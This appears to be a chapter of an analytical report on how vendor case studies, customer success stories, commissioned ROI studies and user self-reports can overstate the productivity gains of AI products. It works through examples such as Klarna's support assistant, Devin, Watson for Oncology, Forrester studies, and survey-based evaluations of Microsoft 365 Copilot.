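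Suppose 1,000 patients have X-rays and 200 of them have a fracture. At the funded studies' rates, the software would find 188 fractures and raise 112 false alarms. At the other studies' rates, it would find 178 fractures and raise 80 false alarms. The software therefore looked better at finding fractures in the funded studies but worse at avoiding false alarms, and a hospital might prefer either result. The confidence intervals also overlap, and Husarek and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

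Part of the gap may come from how the studies determined whether a fracture was present. Most compared the software's readings with those of experts looking at the same kind of X-ray, who can miss the same faint fractures as the software. Two studies used CT scans or CT reports, a stricter check, and found sensitivities of only 0.42 and 0.72. Neither had industry funding, so both lowered the average for independent studies.

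*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a 2026 meta-analysis of software that detects the eye disease age-related macular degeneration, also compared studies with and without vendor involvement. Specificity was 0.96 with a vendor and 0.88 without (*p* = 0.07), and sensitivity was 0.93 and 0.89 (*p* = 0.21). Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance. If the difference in specificity is real, it is large in practice, with a false-alarm rate of 12% in the independent studies and 4% in those involving a vendor.

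Comparisons like these may miss many company ties if they rely on funding statements. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of 36 commercial eye-imaging products. The manufacturer directly funded 14 of the studies, but its own researchers co-wrote 80. Fifty were independent in both respects, and seven products had no peer-reviewed evidence. For radiology software, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found manufacturer funding in 17% of the studies that described their funding, but direct ties between authors and manufacturer in about half of all studies. An analyst who sorts studies by funding alone will count some with company co-authors as independent, so the measured gap may be too small.

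Measurements of this kind are harder to find for chatbots and coding assistants. A 2026 review of coding assistants by researchers in Leipzig found no significant difference between gray literature, meaning work published outside the usual academic channels, and other literature. But this is weak evidence about vendors, because a doctoral thesis can be gray literature and a vendor's own experiment can appear in a leading journal. In education, Cheung and Slavin found smaller effects in unpublished documents than in published articles, while Wolf found larger effects in developers' studies.

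### What carries over to AI

Of the ways sponsorship inflates results, selective publication probably carries over best to AI vendor case studies. A drug company spends about $35 million on an average late-stage trial, by the estimate Oostrom cites, and usually has to register it. An AI vendor can run a dozen customer pilots in a quarter without registering them or reporting the results to a regulator. The vendor therefore has more results to choose from than a drug company does, and fewer people know what it left out.

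AI vendors can also inflate results through their choice of test and comparison. A vendor can write an evaluation around tasks its product was built for, much as a developer writes a vocabulary test around the words it taught. Oostrom found that drug companies tended to test their products against weaker competitors, and an AI vendor can do the same by comparing its new model with a rival's old one.

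Developers can also raise a product's measured performance by operating it themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of tools for diagnosing fungal infections, notes that when a tool's makers prepare the samples and interpret the output, they avoid errors that ordinary clinicians will make. The accuracy figure may be correct for expert users, but most customers are not experts in the product.

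Companies can influence a field without changing any individual study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Those researchers' work then makes up a larger share of the research people read. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) estimates that the share of AI papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. That paper measured citations but not whether the results favoured the funders, so it shows that companies have an opportunity for this kind of influence without showing how much they have gained from it.

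Other features of medicine and education do not carry over to AI. A drug is the same molecule in every trial, whereas an AI product may change between the vendor's study and the independent one. Only 35 of the 131 eye-imaging studies reported the model version, so it is hard to tell whether two studies tested the same product. But outsiders can repeat many AI tests far more cheaply than a drug trial, so they should catch exaggerated test scores more easily.

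Dividing a vendor's claim by 1.7 does not reliably give the true figure. The ratio describes gains in test scores from school programs. Applied to a sensitivity of 0.94, it would give 0.55, which nothing in the fracture studies supports. Because the ratio is an average, it would correct too much for a vendor that registered its trial and published everything, and too little for one that picked its best five customers. Division also can't turn a gain into a loss, so a claimed saving of 20% would become 12% even if the product slows people down. For the useless product whose best five customers averaged a 34-point gain, dividing by 1.7 would still leave a gain of 20 points.

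## Customer success stories and commissioned return-on-investment studies

A success story usually begins with the vendor's sales or support staff, who know which customers are happy and suggest one to the marketing department. The customer supplies most of the figures, sometimes with the vendor's help. The vendor writes the text and both companies approve it, so either can remove a sentence it finds embarrassing. Some vendors offer customers a discount, early access to new features or a speaking slot for taking part, and readers seldom learn the terms. If the customer later stops using the product, the vendor can delete the page or leave it up.

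Customers can have their own reasons to praise a product. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, lists the consultancy Cognizant among its customers in *How Nubank refactors millions of lines of code to improve engineering efficiency*, but Cognizant also brings Devin to its own clients. A story can also promote two vendors' products. Microsoft reports that the software company Visma halved its engineering costs with Devin, and promotes its own Copilot and Azure on the same page.

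Buyers pay attention to these stories partly because they have little other evidence. In *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), one head of procurement said that so many AI vendors were emailing that the company relied heavily on recommendations from peers.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced a customer-service assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers were about as satisfied as they were with human agents. The story also includes a forecast that the assistant would improve Klarna's 2024 profit by $40 million.

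The claim spread quickly. Shares in Teleperformance, which runs call centres, fell sharply. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* reports that every company the investment firm spoke to wanted to know how to get "the Klarna customer support thing".

The fall from 11 minutes to 2 probably overstates how much faster the assistant was at the same work. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that many of Klarna's inquiries are simple and repetitive, and that harder ones go to people. If human agents took 5 minutes on an easy question and 23 on a hard one, and two-thirds of questions were easy, their average would be 11 minutes. An assistant that answered only the easy questions, in 2 minutes each, would have cut the time for those from 5 minutes to 2. Equal satisfaction scores are also hard to interpret, because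 customers with easy questions are probably easier to please.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said that the company had given cost too much weight, which had led to "lower quality", and that customers would now always have the option of a human. This was a smaller reversal than it sounds. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) describes a pilot with two remote agents. Klarna hoped they would be the start of a workforce that would replace the few thousand human agents it still outsourced. Readers of the 2024 story may not have realised that Klarna still had these thousands of agents. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that it would continue not to replace employees who left, except for freelance customer-service agents. It was also keeping the assistant, which readers of the 2025 headlines may have missed.

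By November 2025, according to Klarna, its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive reports that Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose 19% year over year in the third quarter, from $42 million to $50 million. The savings could still be real, because active users rose 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. But the $60 million figure depends on what Klarna would have spent without the assistant, which outsiders cannot check from the published accounts.

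Klarna has continued to expand its use of AI. In its results for the end of 2025, Klarna (2026) reported that revenue had risen 104% since late 2022 while headcount had fallen 49%, and it credited AI. Some of the fall in headcount may have come from outsourcing, which Klarna increased over the same period. In November 2026, Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal shopping assistant (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). OpenAI's page still showed the first-month figures in June 2026, more than two years after Klarna produced them.

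### Devin at launch, in testing and at two banks

Cognition launched Devin in March 2024 as an autonomous software engineer, with a video of it completing a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. In April, software developer Carl Brown objected that Devin had not done the advertised job and had generated errors in its own code and then fixed them. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, the person who posted the job then supported Brown's account.

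Independent tests followed once Devin went on general sale in December 2024. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave it 20 tasks from their work at Answer.AI, a research lab. Devin succeeded at 3, failed at 14 and had inconclusive results on 3. It succeeded at the first two tasks but at only one of the other 18. If the team had written a testimonial after those first two, it would have been sincere and enthusiastic. The team could not predict which tasks would work, and one member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature before writing it by hand in about 90 minutes.

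The test was small, and its tasks were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, 3 successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 38%. Some tasks relied on Answer.AI's own programming tools, which gave Devin particular trouble, and one task turned out to be impossible.

One engineer's assessment of Devin became more favorable within four months. In *Testing Devin*, tuliren (2024), an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, reported one full success and one partial success from ten tasks. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (2025) called the $500 monthly fee a good investment but warned that Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. Devin may have improved, or the engineer may have learned which tasks to give it.

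Cognition's customers report much larger gains. The Brazilian digital bank Nubank used Devin to move about 100,000 pieces of data-processing code to a new structure. In its story about the project, Cognition gives the gain in engineering time as 8-fold in the banner, 12-fold in the overview and 8- to 12-fold in the results. Cognition compares the hours an engineer would typically need for a piece with the hours engineers spent instructing Devin and reviewing its work. It also claims a cost saving of more than 20-fold.

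These two claims cannot both describe the full cost. If engineers still spend a twelfth of the original hours, their time alone costs about 8% of the original amount at the same wages, but a 20-fold saving would leave only 5% for everything. Cognition explains that the cost figure compares running Devin with having an engineer do the task, which seems to leave out the reviewers. If Devin costs 5% of the original amount and the reviewers cost between 8% and 12.5%, the total saving is still very large, at about 6- to 7.5-fold, before counting the work of preparing examples to train Devin on.

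Nubank's results are compatible with Answer.AI's. Nubank had tens of thousands of similar tasks, and Cognition fine-tuned Devin on examples that engineers had already completed by hand. Answer.AI gave Devin a mix of small, unrelated jobs. A buyer with a huge, repetitive migration could learn a lot from Nubank's story, but Answer.AI's test was probably the better guide at the time for a buyer with varied work.

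According to Cognition's *How Itaú Deployed AI Across the SDLC at Global-Finance Scale*, another customer, the bank Itaú Unibanco, first compared teams using Devin with teams that did not. It stopped because people kept finding new uses for Devin, which did not suit a test built around separate tasks. The bank then watched one team that had fully committed to Devin, and that team delivered twice as many releases as planned. The new uses are a good reason not to time individual tasks, but Itaú could still have given Devin to randomly chosen teams and compared everything they delivered over three months with what other teams delivered. The plan is a poor substitute for a control group because it may have been too cautious.

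The headline figures in the Itaú story are a 6-fold faster migration of 59 services and a 5-fold faster migration of 800 database objects. Further down the page, Cognition reports a 20–30% increase in throughput across the bank. A buyer who expects the headline gain on all of its engineering work will be disappointed, even if every number is accurate.

Cognition has grown fast since those early tests. New Market Pitch's *How's Cognition doing these days?* cites the company's own May 2026 figures of a $26 billion valuation and about $492 million in annualized revenue from Devin. A profile by pablordoricaw quotes Cognition's November 2025 review, which reports that 67% of Devin's proposed code changes were merged, up from 34% in 2024. The increase suggests that Devin improved, though the share would also rise if users learned to avoid giving it hard tasks.

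Cognition now also offers customers a productivity guarantee. An AI agent estimates how many hours of useful work Devin has done, and the company checked those estimates against customers' own. Cognition's *AI should earn its keep* argues that individual errors average out over many tasks. Averaging reduces random errors, but it does not remove a bias that most users share, such as overestimating how long a job would have taken by hand. Cognition acknowledges that estimating these hours does not replace measuring the return on investment.

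### IBM Watson for Oncology

A peer-reviewed customer study can have similar weaknesses. One example tested Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments that IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar et al., 2018) compared the system's advice on 638 breast cancers with the decisions of specialists at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, and found agreement in 93% of cases. Several of the authors worked for IBM.

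The standard for agreement was generous: Watson had to rate the specialists' choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration". The specialists also reviewed the disagreements a second time, without knowing which recommendation was Watson's, to allow for treatments that had become available since their first decision. Because this review covered only disagreements, it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Agreement also does not show that patients did better, since the hospital's specialists were already making these decisions without Watson.

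In July 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. According to those documents, the system had learned from a small number of hypothetical patients rather than real ones. In 2022 IBM sold much of its health-data business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

### How a Forrester study produces its percentage

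Vendors can also pay for studies that look more like research, such as the *Total Economic Impact* studies sold by Forrester's consulting arm, which estimate the financial return on a product. The vendor usually supplies the names of customers to interview. Forrester's analysts interview these customers, often only a handful of people, without the vendor present, and sometimes add a survey. The vendor can comment on the draft, but Forrester keeps editorial control.

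The analysts then invent a *composite* company based on the customers they interviewed and estimate its costs and benefits, typically over three years. They lower the benefits and raise the costs to allow for risk, and discount future amounts. The return is the benefits minus the costs, divided by the costs. Forrester's 2025 study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, reported a return of 116%, which means $2.16 in benefits for every dollar spent.

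An invented example shows which inputs matter. Suppose interviewees say that an assistant saves each employee two hours a week, over 46 working weeks, and an hour is worth $40. The analysts count half of that time as productive, which gives a benefit of $1,840 per employee a year, and then reduce that figure by 15% for risk. Licences and training cost $600 per employee, and the analysts raise that figure by 10%.

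| Hours saved per week | Adjusted benefit per employee | Adjusted cost per employee | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,564 | $660 | 137% |
| 1 | $782 | $660 | 18% |
| 0.5 | $391 | $660 | −41% |

The risk adjustment lowers the return at two hours, which would otherwise be 207%, but the hours saved affect the result far more, and they come from a few people's estimates. If the vendor put forward customers who save two hours and the average customer saves half an hour, a 15% reduction is far too small to correct the error. The adjustment allows for uncertainty about the composite company, which is based only on customers the analysts met.

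The study may still be useful to a buyer who replaces the composite's wages, licence costs and hours with her own and checks whether the purchase still pays off. The percentage alone is much less useful, though vendors tend to advertise it. Microsoft has withdrawn one of its own return-on-investment claims.

### Failure stories and the 95% headline

Public stories about failure are a selected sample too. A company whose AI project failed has little reason to announce it, so the public tends to hear about failures that a journalist, a competitor or a disappointed user wanted to write about. Retelling can also merge separate failures. Accounts of Watson for Oncology often include the $62 million that MD Anderson, a Texas cancer hospital, spent on a different Watson system.

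The best-known failure statistic of 2025, that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Challapally and colleagues for MIT's Project NANDA. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They report that 60% of organizations had evaluated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one.

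By those figures, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. The 95% that did not succeed were made up of the 40% of all organizations that had never evaluated such a tool, another 40% that had evaluated one without piloting it, and only 15% that had run a pilot that fell short. Challapally and colleagues share the blame with the headline writers, because they wrote that "just 5% of integrated AI pilots" were extracting millions in value. If the 5% refers to the organizations they interviewed, it amounts to two or three of them.

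The definition of success also changes within the report. In the note to the chart, success means that users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the methods section it means deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable performance indicators, and in the summary it means millions in value. Elsewhere, Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built internally about 33%. The overall rate must fall between those two figures, so "deployment" there must mean something much easier to achieve than the success in the chart.

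A lack of measured profit is also not the same as the "zero return" described in the summary. The same chart shows that 40% of organizations had successfully implemented general-purpose chatbots, and the interviewees often said these helped them. A company may benefit from such tools even if it can't find the benefit in its accounts six months later.

Project NANDA also had a stake in the report's diagnosis. It develops infrastructure that lets AI agents work together, and the report attributes the failures mainly to tools that cannot remember or learn. As a vendor's white paper might, the report recommends agents that can, names NANDA's own framework as part of the solution, and warns that time to act is running out. Challapally and colleagues list many of the study's limitations, including differing definitions of success and possible selection bias, but the 95% figure circulated without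 them.

Gartner, which sells research and advice to businesses, published an even lower figure, 3%, in October 2026. It is comparable to NANDA's 5% only if both figures count the same units and define success in the same way. A Gartner survey of 1,303 respondents, which TechInformed reported in September 2026, shows how much these choices matter. The organizations that Gartner called high performers reported positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. They also regularly stopped weak projects, which may have raised the average of the rest. Low performers did not know the return on 29% of their initiatives. Counting every unknown return as a failure would give a company that measures nothing a success rate of zero, however well its tools work.

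Gartner has a clear commercial interest. In a release of 1 September 2026, Gartner (2026) promoted its AI advice tool and conferences and called itself "the world authority on AI". Evidence that most companies struggle with AI helps to sell such services, and so does evidence that well-managed companies succeed.

### What one case can establish

A single case can show that something is possible, how someone did it and what went wrong. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú in which one engineer, using AI tools that included Devin, built five features of a digital signature service in nine weeks. The plan had called for four engineers and about 18 weeks. The service went into production, and the bank's records show one defect found before release and none after. This is good evidence that one experienced engineer can deliver such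 a project in a large, regulated bank, although the engineer co-wrote the paper and no outsider audited the figures.

The case is much weaker evidence about how much AI saves. Vilas Boas and colleagues report an 88% cut in staffing costs, from R$492,000 to R$60,000. The plan was for four engineers to work six three-week sprints, or 24 engineer-sprints, and the project used one engineer for three sprints, a reduction of 87.5%. The reported saving therefore matches the plan almost exactly and is only as reliable as the plan. The same team had previously delivered four or five features in four sprints, so five features would have taken it four or five sprints rather than six. Compared with that record, the project took 25–40% less time, rather than the 50% implied by the plan, and 81–85% less engineering labour. That is still a striking result, but it comes from one project and omits the work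 of other staff, such as the accessibility specialist who signed off each feature.

One of the main figures also contains an error. Vilas Boas and colleagues write that effort per "complexity point", the bank's unit for the size of a task, fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2, which they call a 51% reduction but would be 75%. At 2.2 hours each, the project's 890 points would also have taken one engineer about 218 hours a week, and a week has only 168. Elsewhere they give 2.2 as the number of points completed per hour, which would mean a plausible 45-hour week. They caution that their two measures of throughput answer different questions, but someone most likely confused the units.

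The practical details are more useful than these totals. Devin drafted detailed specifications under the engineer's supervision, and these guided the later coding. The engineer supervised Devin closely on business rules and let it work alone on routine infrastructure. Vague specifications produced unusable code, and the most frequent cause of rework was undocumented behaviour in the bank's older systems. The engineer had eight years of experience, four of them at the bank, and could recognise when the output was wrong. The arrangement left the project dependent on one engineer, who might fall ill or resign. Vilas Boas and colleagues therefore suggest using two engineers and a part-time product strategist, which they have not yet tested.

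## Surveys of users about their own productivity

A survey can reach thousands of users, including people a marketing department would never pick for a success story. But to say how much time AI saved her, a respondent has to estimate, usually from memory, how long the work would have taken without it. She may be badly wrong about that even if she knows that a report took her two hours with the assistant. Researchers call the saving she reports a *self-reported gain*.

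### Microsoft's claim about Copilot

The US National Advertising Division (2025), which the advertising industry set up to regulate itself, dealt with this problem in a decision on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It opened the case on its own initiative. Microsoft had stated on its website that 67% of users "say they are more productive" after 6 weeks, 70% after 10 weeks and 75% after more than 10. The figures came from a survey of 885 people who used Copilot at work. They used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to answer questions about its benefits and the time it saved.

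Microsoft argued that people must perceive a benefit from Copilot before they will use it and gain from it. The Division replied that people generally know Copilot is meant to raise productivity, which may bias their answers. It concluded that the survey showed perceived productivity and did not support an objective claim.

The Division found that the exact percentages and periods made Microsoft's sentence an objective claim, even though the word "say" presented them as users' own reports. The Division judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, and has long held that a literally true statement can mislead. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. That seems fair even though the sentence was accurate, because few buyers would care how many users say they are more productive unless they took it as evidence of higher productivity.

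The share of users who felt more productive may also have risen from 67% to 75% because some of those who didn't feel more productive stopped using Copilot, a possibility the decision does not discuss. The survey compared people who had used Copilot for three to six weeks, seven to ten weeks and longer. Suppose 100 people start using it and 67 of them feel more productive. If 11 of the other 33 stop and the survey reaches only those still using it, the share rises to 67 out of 89, or 75%, without anyone changing their mind.

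During the inquiry, Microsoft said that it had permanently withdrawn five other claims in the ordinary course of business:

- users completed everyday tasks 29% faster;
- they wrote a first draft 43% faster;
- Copilot saved 420 hours a day;
- 71% of users said it saved them time on mundane tasks;
- the projected return on investment over three years was between 112% and 457%.

The National Advertising Division therefore did not judge these claims on their merits, so its decision is not evidence that they were false. At least one of them meant little without the number of users, since a daily saving of 420 hours is about 25 minutes each for 1,000 users but two and a half minutes each for 10,000.

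The Division was more favourable to Microsoft's claims about capability, and accepted its demonstrations as adequate support for saying that Copilot can summarise documents and draft new content. It objected to words such as "seamlessly", because users of the Business Chat feature had to copy text into Word or PowerPoint by hand. Microsoft replied that it disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing and what its advertising implied, but would follow the recommendations.

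### Perceived and measured results in programming

Research on coding assistants gives some idea of how much it matters whether productivity is self-reported or measured. The review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, Leipzig University, 2026) classified 167 results from studies of programmers' productivity as either perceived, meaning reported by the programmers, or objective, meaning drawn from sources such as timed tasks and records of code changes.

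| Type of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Objective | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 1.3% | 14.3% |

Negative results were about twice as common among the objective measurements. One likely reason is that many agreement scales cannot record harm. A programmer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down. Suppose an assistant speeds up 60 programmers out of 100, slows down 20 and has no effect on the other 20. If they all answer accurately, 60% will agree and 40% will disagree. An assistant that sped up 60 and had no effect on the other 40 would get the same result. A scale running from "much slower" to "much faster" would distinguish the two cases without adding a question.

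None of the 37 results that studies reported as shares of respondents was negative, partly because the review generally classified such a result by its most common answer. A survey in which 30% of programmers reported harm and 60% reported a benefit would count as positive.

Wittig and colleagues describe their statistical tests as exploratory because the tests assumed the results were independent, though several often came from the same paper. One enthusiastic group of programmers who answered ten questions could therefore supply ten positive results. The perceived and objective results also came largely from different people doing different work, so the gap between 71.1% and 54.5% does not measure how much an individual overestimates. The gap also reflects only the direction of effects, not their size. Positive results outnumbered negative ones by almost four to one even among the objective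 measurements.

In studies that covered programmers' views of the assistant itself, five of eight results were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output. People can apparently be quite critical of an assistant's reliability and still believe that it makes them faster.

### Speed and value

Even an accurate estimate of speed can exaggerate the benefit of AI. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of her week on work that AI does not affect, and four hours using AI to build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so she can truthfully report that she is 3.9 times as fast. If the website hardly matters to her project, AI has barely increased the value of her week's work.

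METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It ran the survey from February to April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents about value in three ways, including how many months it would have taken them without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median estimates of value with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without it.

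The gap between speed and value is in the direction METR expected, but the spread among the value questions is a problem because a median gain of 40% would lead to very different decisions than one of 100%. Answers to two of the questions differed noticeably when they should have roughly matched, since someone who would produce half as much value without AI should need two months without it to match one month's work with it.

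METR also doubts the size of the gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have thought more about AI or held unusual views. In a 2025 trial, METR had found that programmers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group in the new survey, perhaps because knowing about that trial made them more realistic. They may also have overcorrected or had different work to do. METR weakly favours the first explanation, but it ran the trial, so it is not a neutral judge.

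METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more described results that seemed beyond what AI agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was in quantity rather than value. It could not judge the other two. This was an informal check of the most extreme answers, so it is weak evidence about the typical respondent.

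METR removed only 10 of its original 359 respondents for poor-quality answers, but this offers limited reassurance because people can be consistently wrong. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. This fits with a large perceived benefit, but nobody had to pay, and much of the value of an employee's extra output goes to the employer.

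### Surveys by AI companies

AI companies have surveyed both their own staff and outside users. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. They also estimated, from memory in the same survey, that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. Anyone who felt that AI was advancing quickly might have remembered the previous year as less productive than it was.

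Anthropic acknowledges other weaknesses in the survey. Responses were not anonymous, so employees may have felt pressure to praise their company's product. About half of the respondents answered posts in internal chat channels, and the rest answered direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. People with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to take part.

The respondents also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. If that share holds for the average employee, it amounts to about 16% of that employee's work. Some of it was probably valuable, such as extra experiments, and some was nice to have. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count the time such tasks would have taken by hand, which would inflate their estimates, as in the example of the researcher's website.

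Anthropic let respondents report that a type of task took them longer with Claude, and some said it took significantly longer. They attributed this to debugging and understanding code they had not written, though a few said Claude had helped them persist with tasks they would once have abandoned. If respondents could only have chosen how strongly they agreed that Claude saves time, the results would not have shown either group.

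Anthropic also argues that its employees may gain more than the programmers in METR's trial because they have learned which tasks to give Claude. In interviews, the employees said they avoided giving Claude work that depended on knowledge it lacked, which was one of the conditions METR had linked to slower work. Choosing tasks well could well produce a larger gain, but it does not make people better at estimating it.

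*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google survey of more than 600 scientists outside the company. They said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. The three researchers who led the project all had positions at Google or Google DeepMind, and they worked with the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists had less reason to please Google than Anthropic's employees had to please Anthropic, but they faced the same difficulty in imagining their week without AI.

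The survey is more informative about what the saved time leads to. Scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which suggests that they can generate ideas faster than they can test them. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output, which Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) emphasised. A good survey question has to make clear whether the reported saving already subtracts that time. Google has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate either problem, so these findings deserve somewhat more trust than the headline saving, although they are also self-reports.

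OpenAI's figure of 98% requires more caution because it comes from forecasts rather than reports of anything that has happened. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers, and reported that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 respondents had to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI.

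Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey that asked a broader group of researchers a different question. Only 22% of American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. The surveys do not contradict each other, because a researcher could reasonably expect faster discovery in her field without expecting her own work to improve. But a vendor that asks its own users about the speed of future discoveries will get a much more favorable percentage to publish.

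### Copilot in the British government

A customer can also have a stake in a favourable result. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial that the British government ran as part of its drive to adopt AI. From October to December 2024, 20,000 employees in 12 organizations had Copilot licences. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 of them answered a survey and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, equivalent to 13 working days a year.

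Respondents reported the time they saved by choosing from bands between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour". The analysts used the midpoint of each band and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Capping the top band was cautious, but it does not correct for respondents choosing the wrong band. The trial had no comparison group, and the Government Digital Service could not establish what staff did with the time they saved.

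The respondents also seem to have been keener users than the other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas Microsoft's usage dashboard showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. These figures are not fully comparable, because someone could use Copilot in October and stop in November. About 64% of licence holders did not answer the survey. If none of them had saved any time, the average across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, but the 26-minute average describes the respondents and may not hold for all licence holders.

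Accounts of the trial soon omitted these qualifications. Microsoft wrote that the trial found that AI such as Copilot "saved users an average of 26 minutes per day", without mentioning that users had reported the savings themselves. A government statement to UK Parliament (2025) called the methodology "robust".

One of the 12 organizations, the Department for Business and Trade, ran its own evaluation with 1,000 licences. About 70% went to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), relied mainly on one-week diaries, which 32% of participants returned. Participants recorded each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they used the output and whether they did the task only because they had Copilot. If they discarded the output or would not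 have done the task without Copilot, the analysts counted all the time spent on it as a loss.

An invented example shows how much the method of calculation matters. An official uses Copilot to draft an email in 10 minutes instead of 25. She then makes a slide deck in 30 minutes instead of 60, but doesn't use it. She also spends 12 minutes generating an image that would have taken 40 minutes by hand, though she would never have made it without Copilot. Simple subtraction gives a saving of 73 minutes. The department's method counts the 15 minutes saved on the email as a gain and the 42 minutes spent on the slides and image as a loss, for a net loss of 27 minutes.

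The rule is probably too harsh on new work. If the image made her presentation clearer, it had some value, but the method counts it as having none. The official's estimate of 25 minutes for the email may also be wrong. But the diary entries covered particular tasks finished only days earlier, and the time saved on those should be easier to judge than an average saving over several months.

The department found that Copilot saved a little time on most types of task, especially writing, but scheduling and generating images took longer with it. It found no evidence that the savings had improved productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* mentioned the lack of evidence in its headline.

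That finding is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect. The department interviewed only six colleagues without Copilot, and it observed six people performing tasks with the tool and five without it. A saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and a study this small could easily miss it. The department's results cast more doubt on the claim that saving time increases output than on the claim that Copilot saves some time.

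A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), included a larger comparison group. It combined a survey of 1,716 users with a survey of other staff and an econometric analysis. The average saving was 19 minutes a day, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026). With a comparison group, users don't have to imagine working without Copilot, but both groups may still misjudge their time, and they may differ in other ways. The figure could be lower because the design was better, but the department also has different staff and ran its trial for six months rather than three.

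### What surveys measure well

Surveys are much better at measuring satisfaction than productivity, because users know whether they like a tool. In the cross-government trial, 82% said they would not want to return to working without Copilot. In the Department for Business and Trade, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied, and neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied than others. A manager deciding who should get a limited number of licences could use that result without knowing how much time Copilot saved.

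People can also report fairly easily whether and how they use AI, since they only have to remember what they did. Aiken et al. cite a rise in the share of researchers using AI, from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. Researchers can sometimes check such answers against usage records. In the cross-government trial, both the survey and Microsoft's dashboard showed heavy use of Copilot in Teams, the government's meeting and messaging software. Some policy staff also explained in their own words why they were reluctant to use Copilot, which the records could not have shown.

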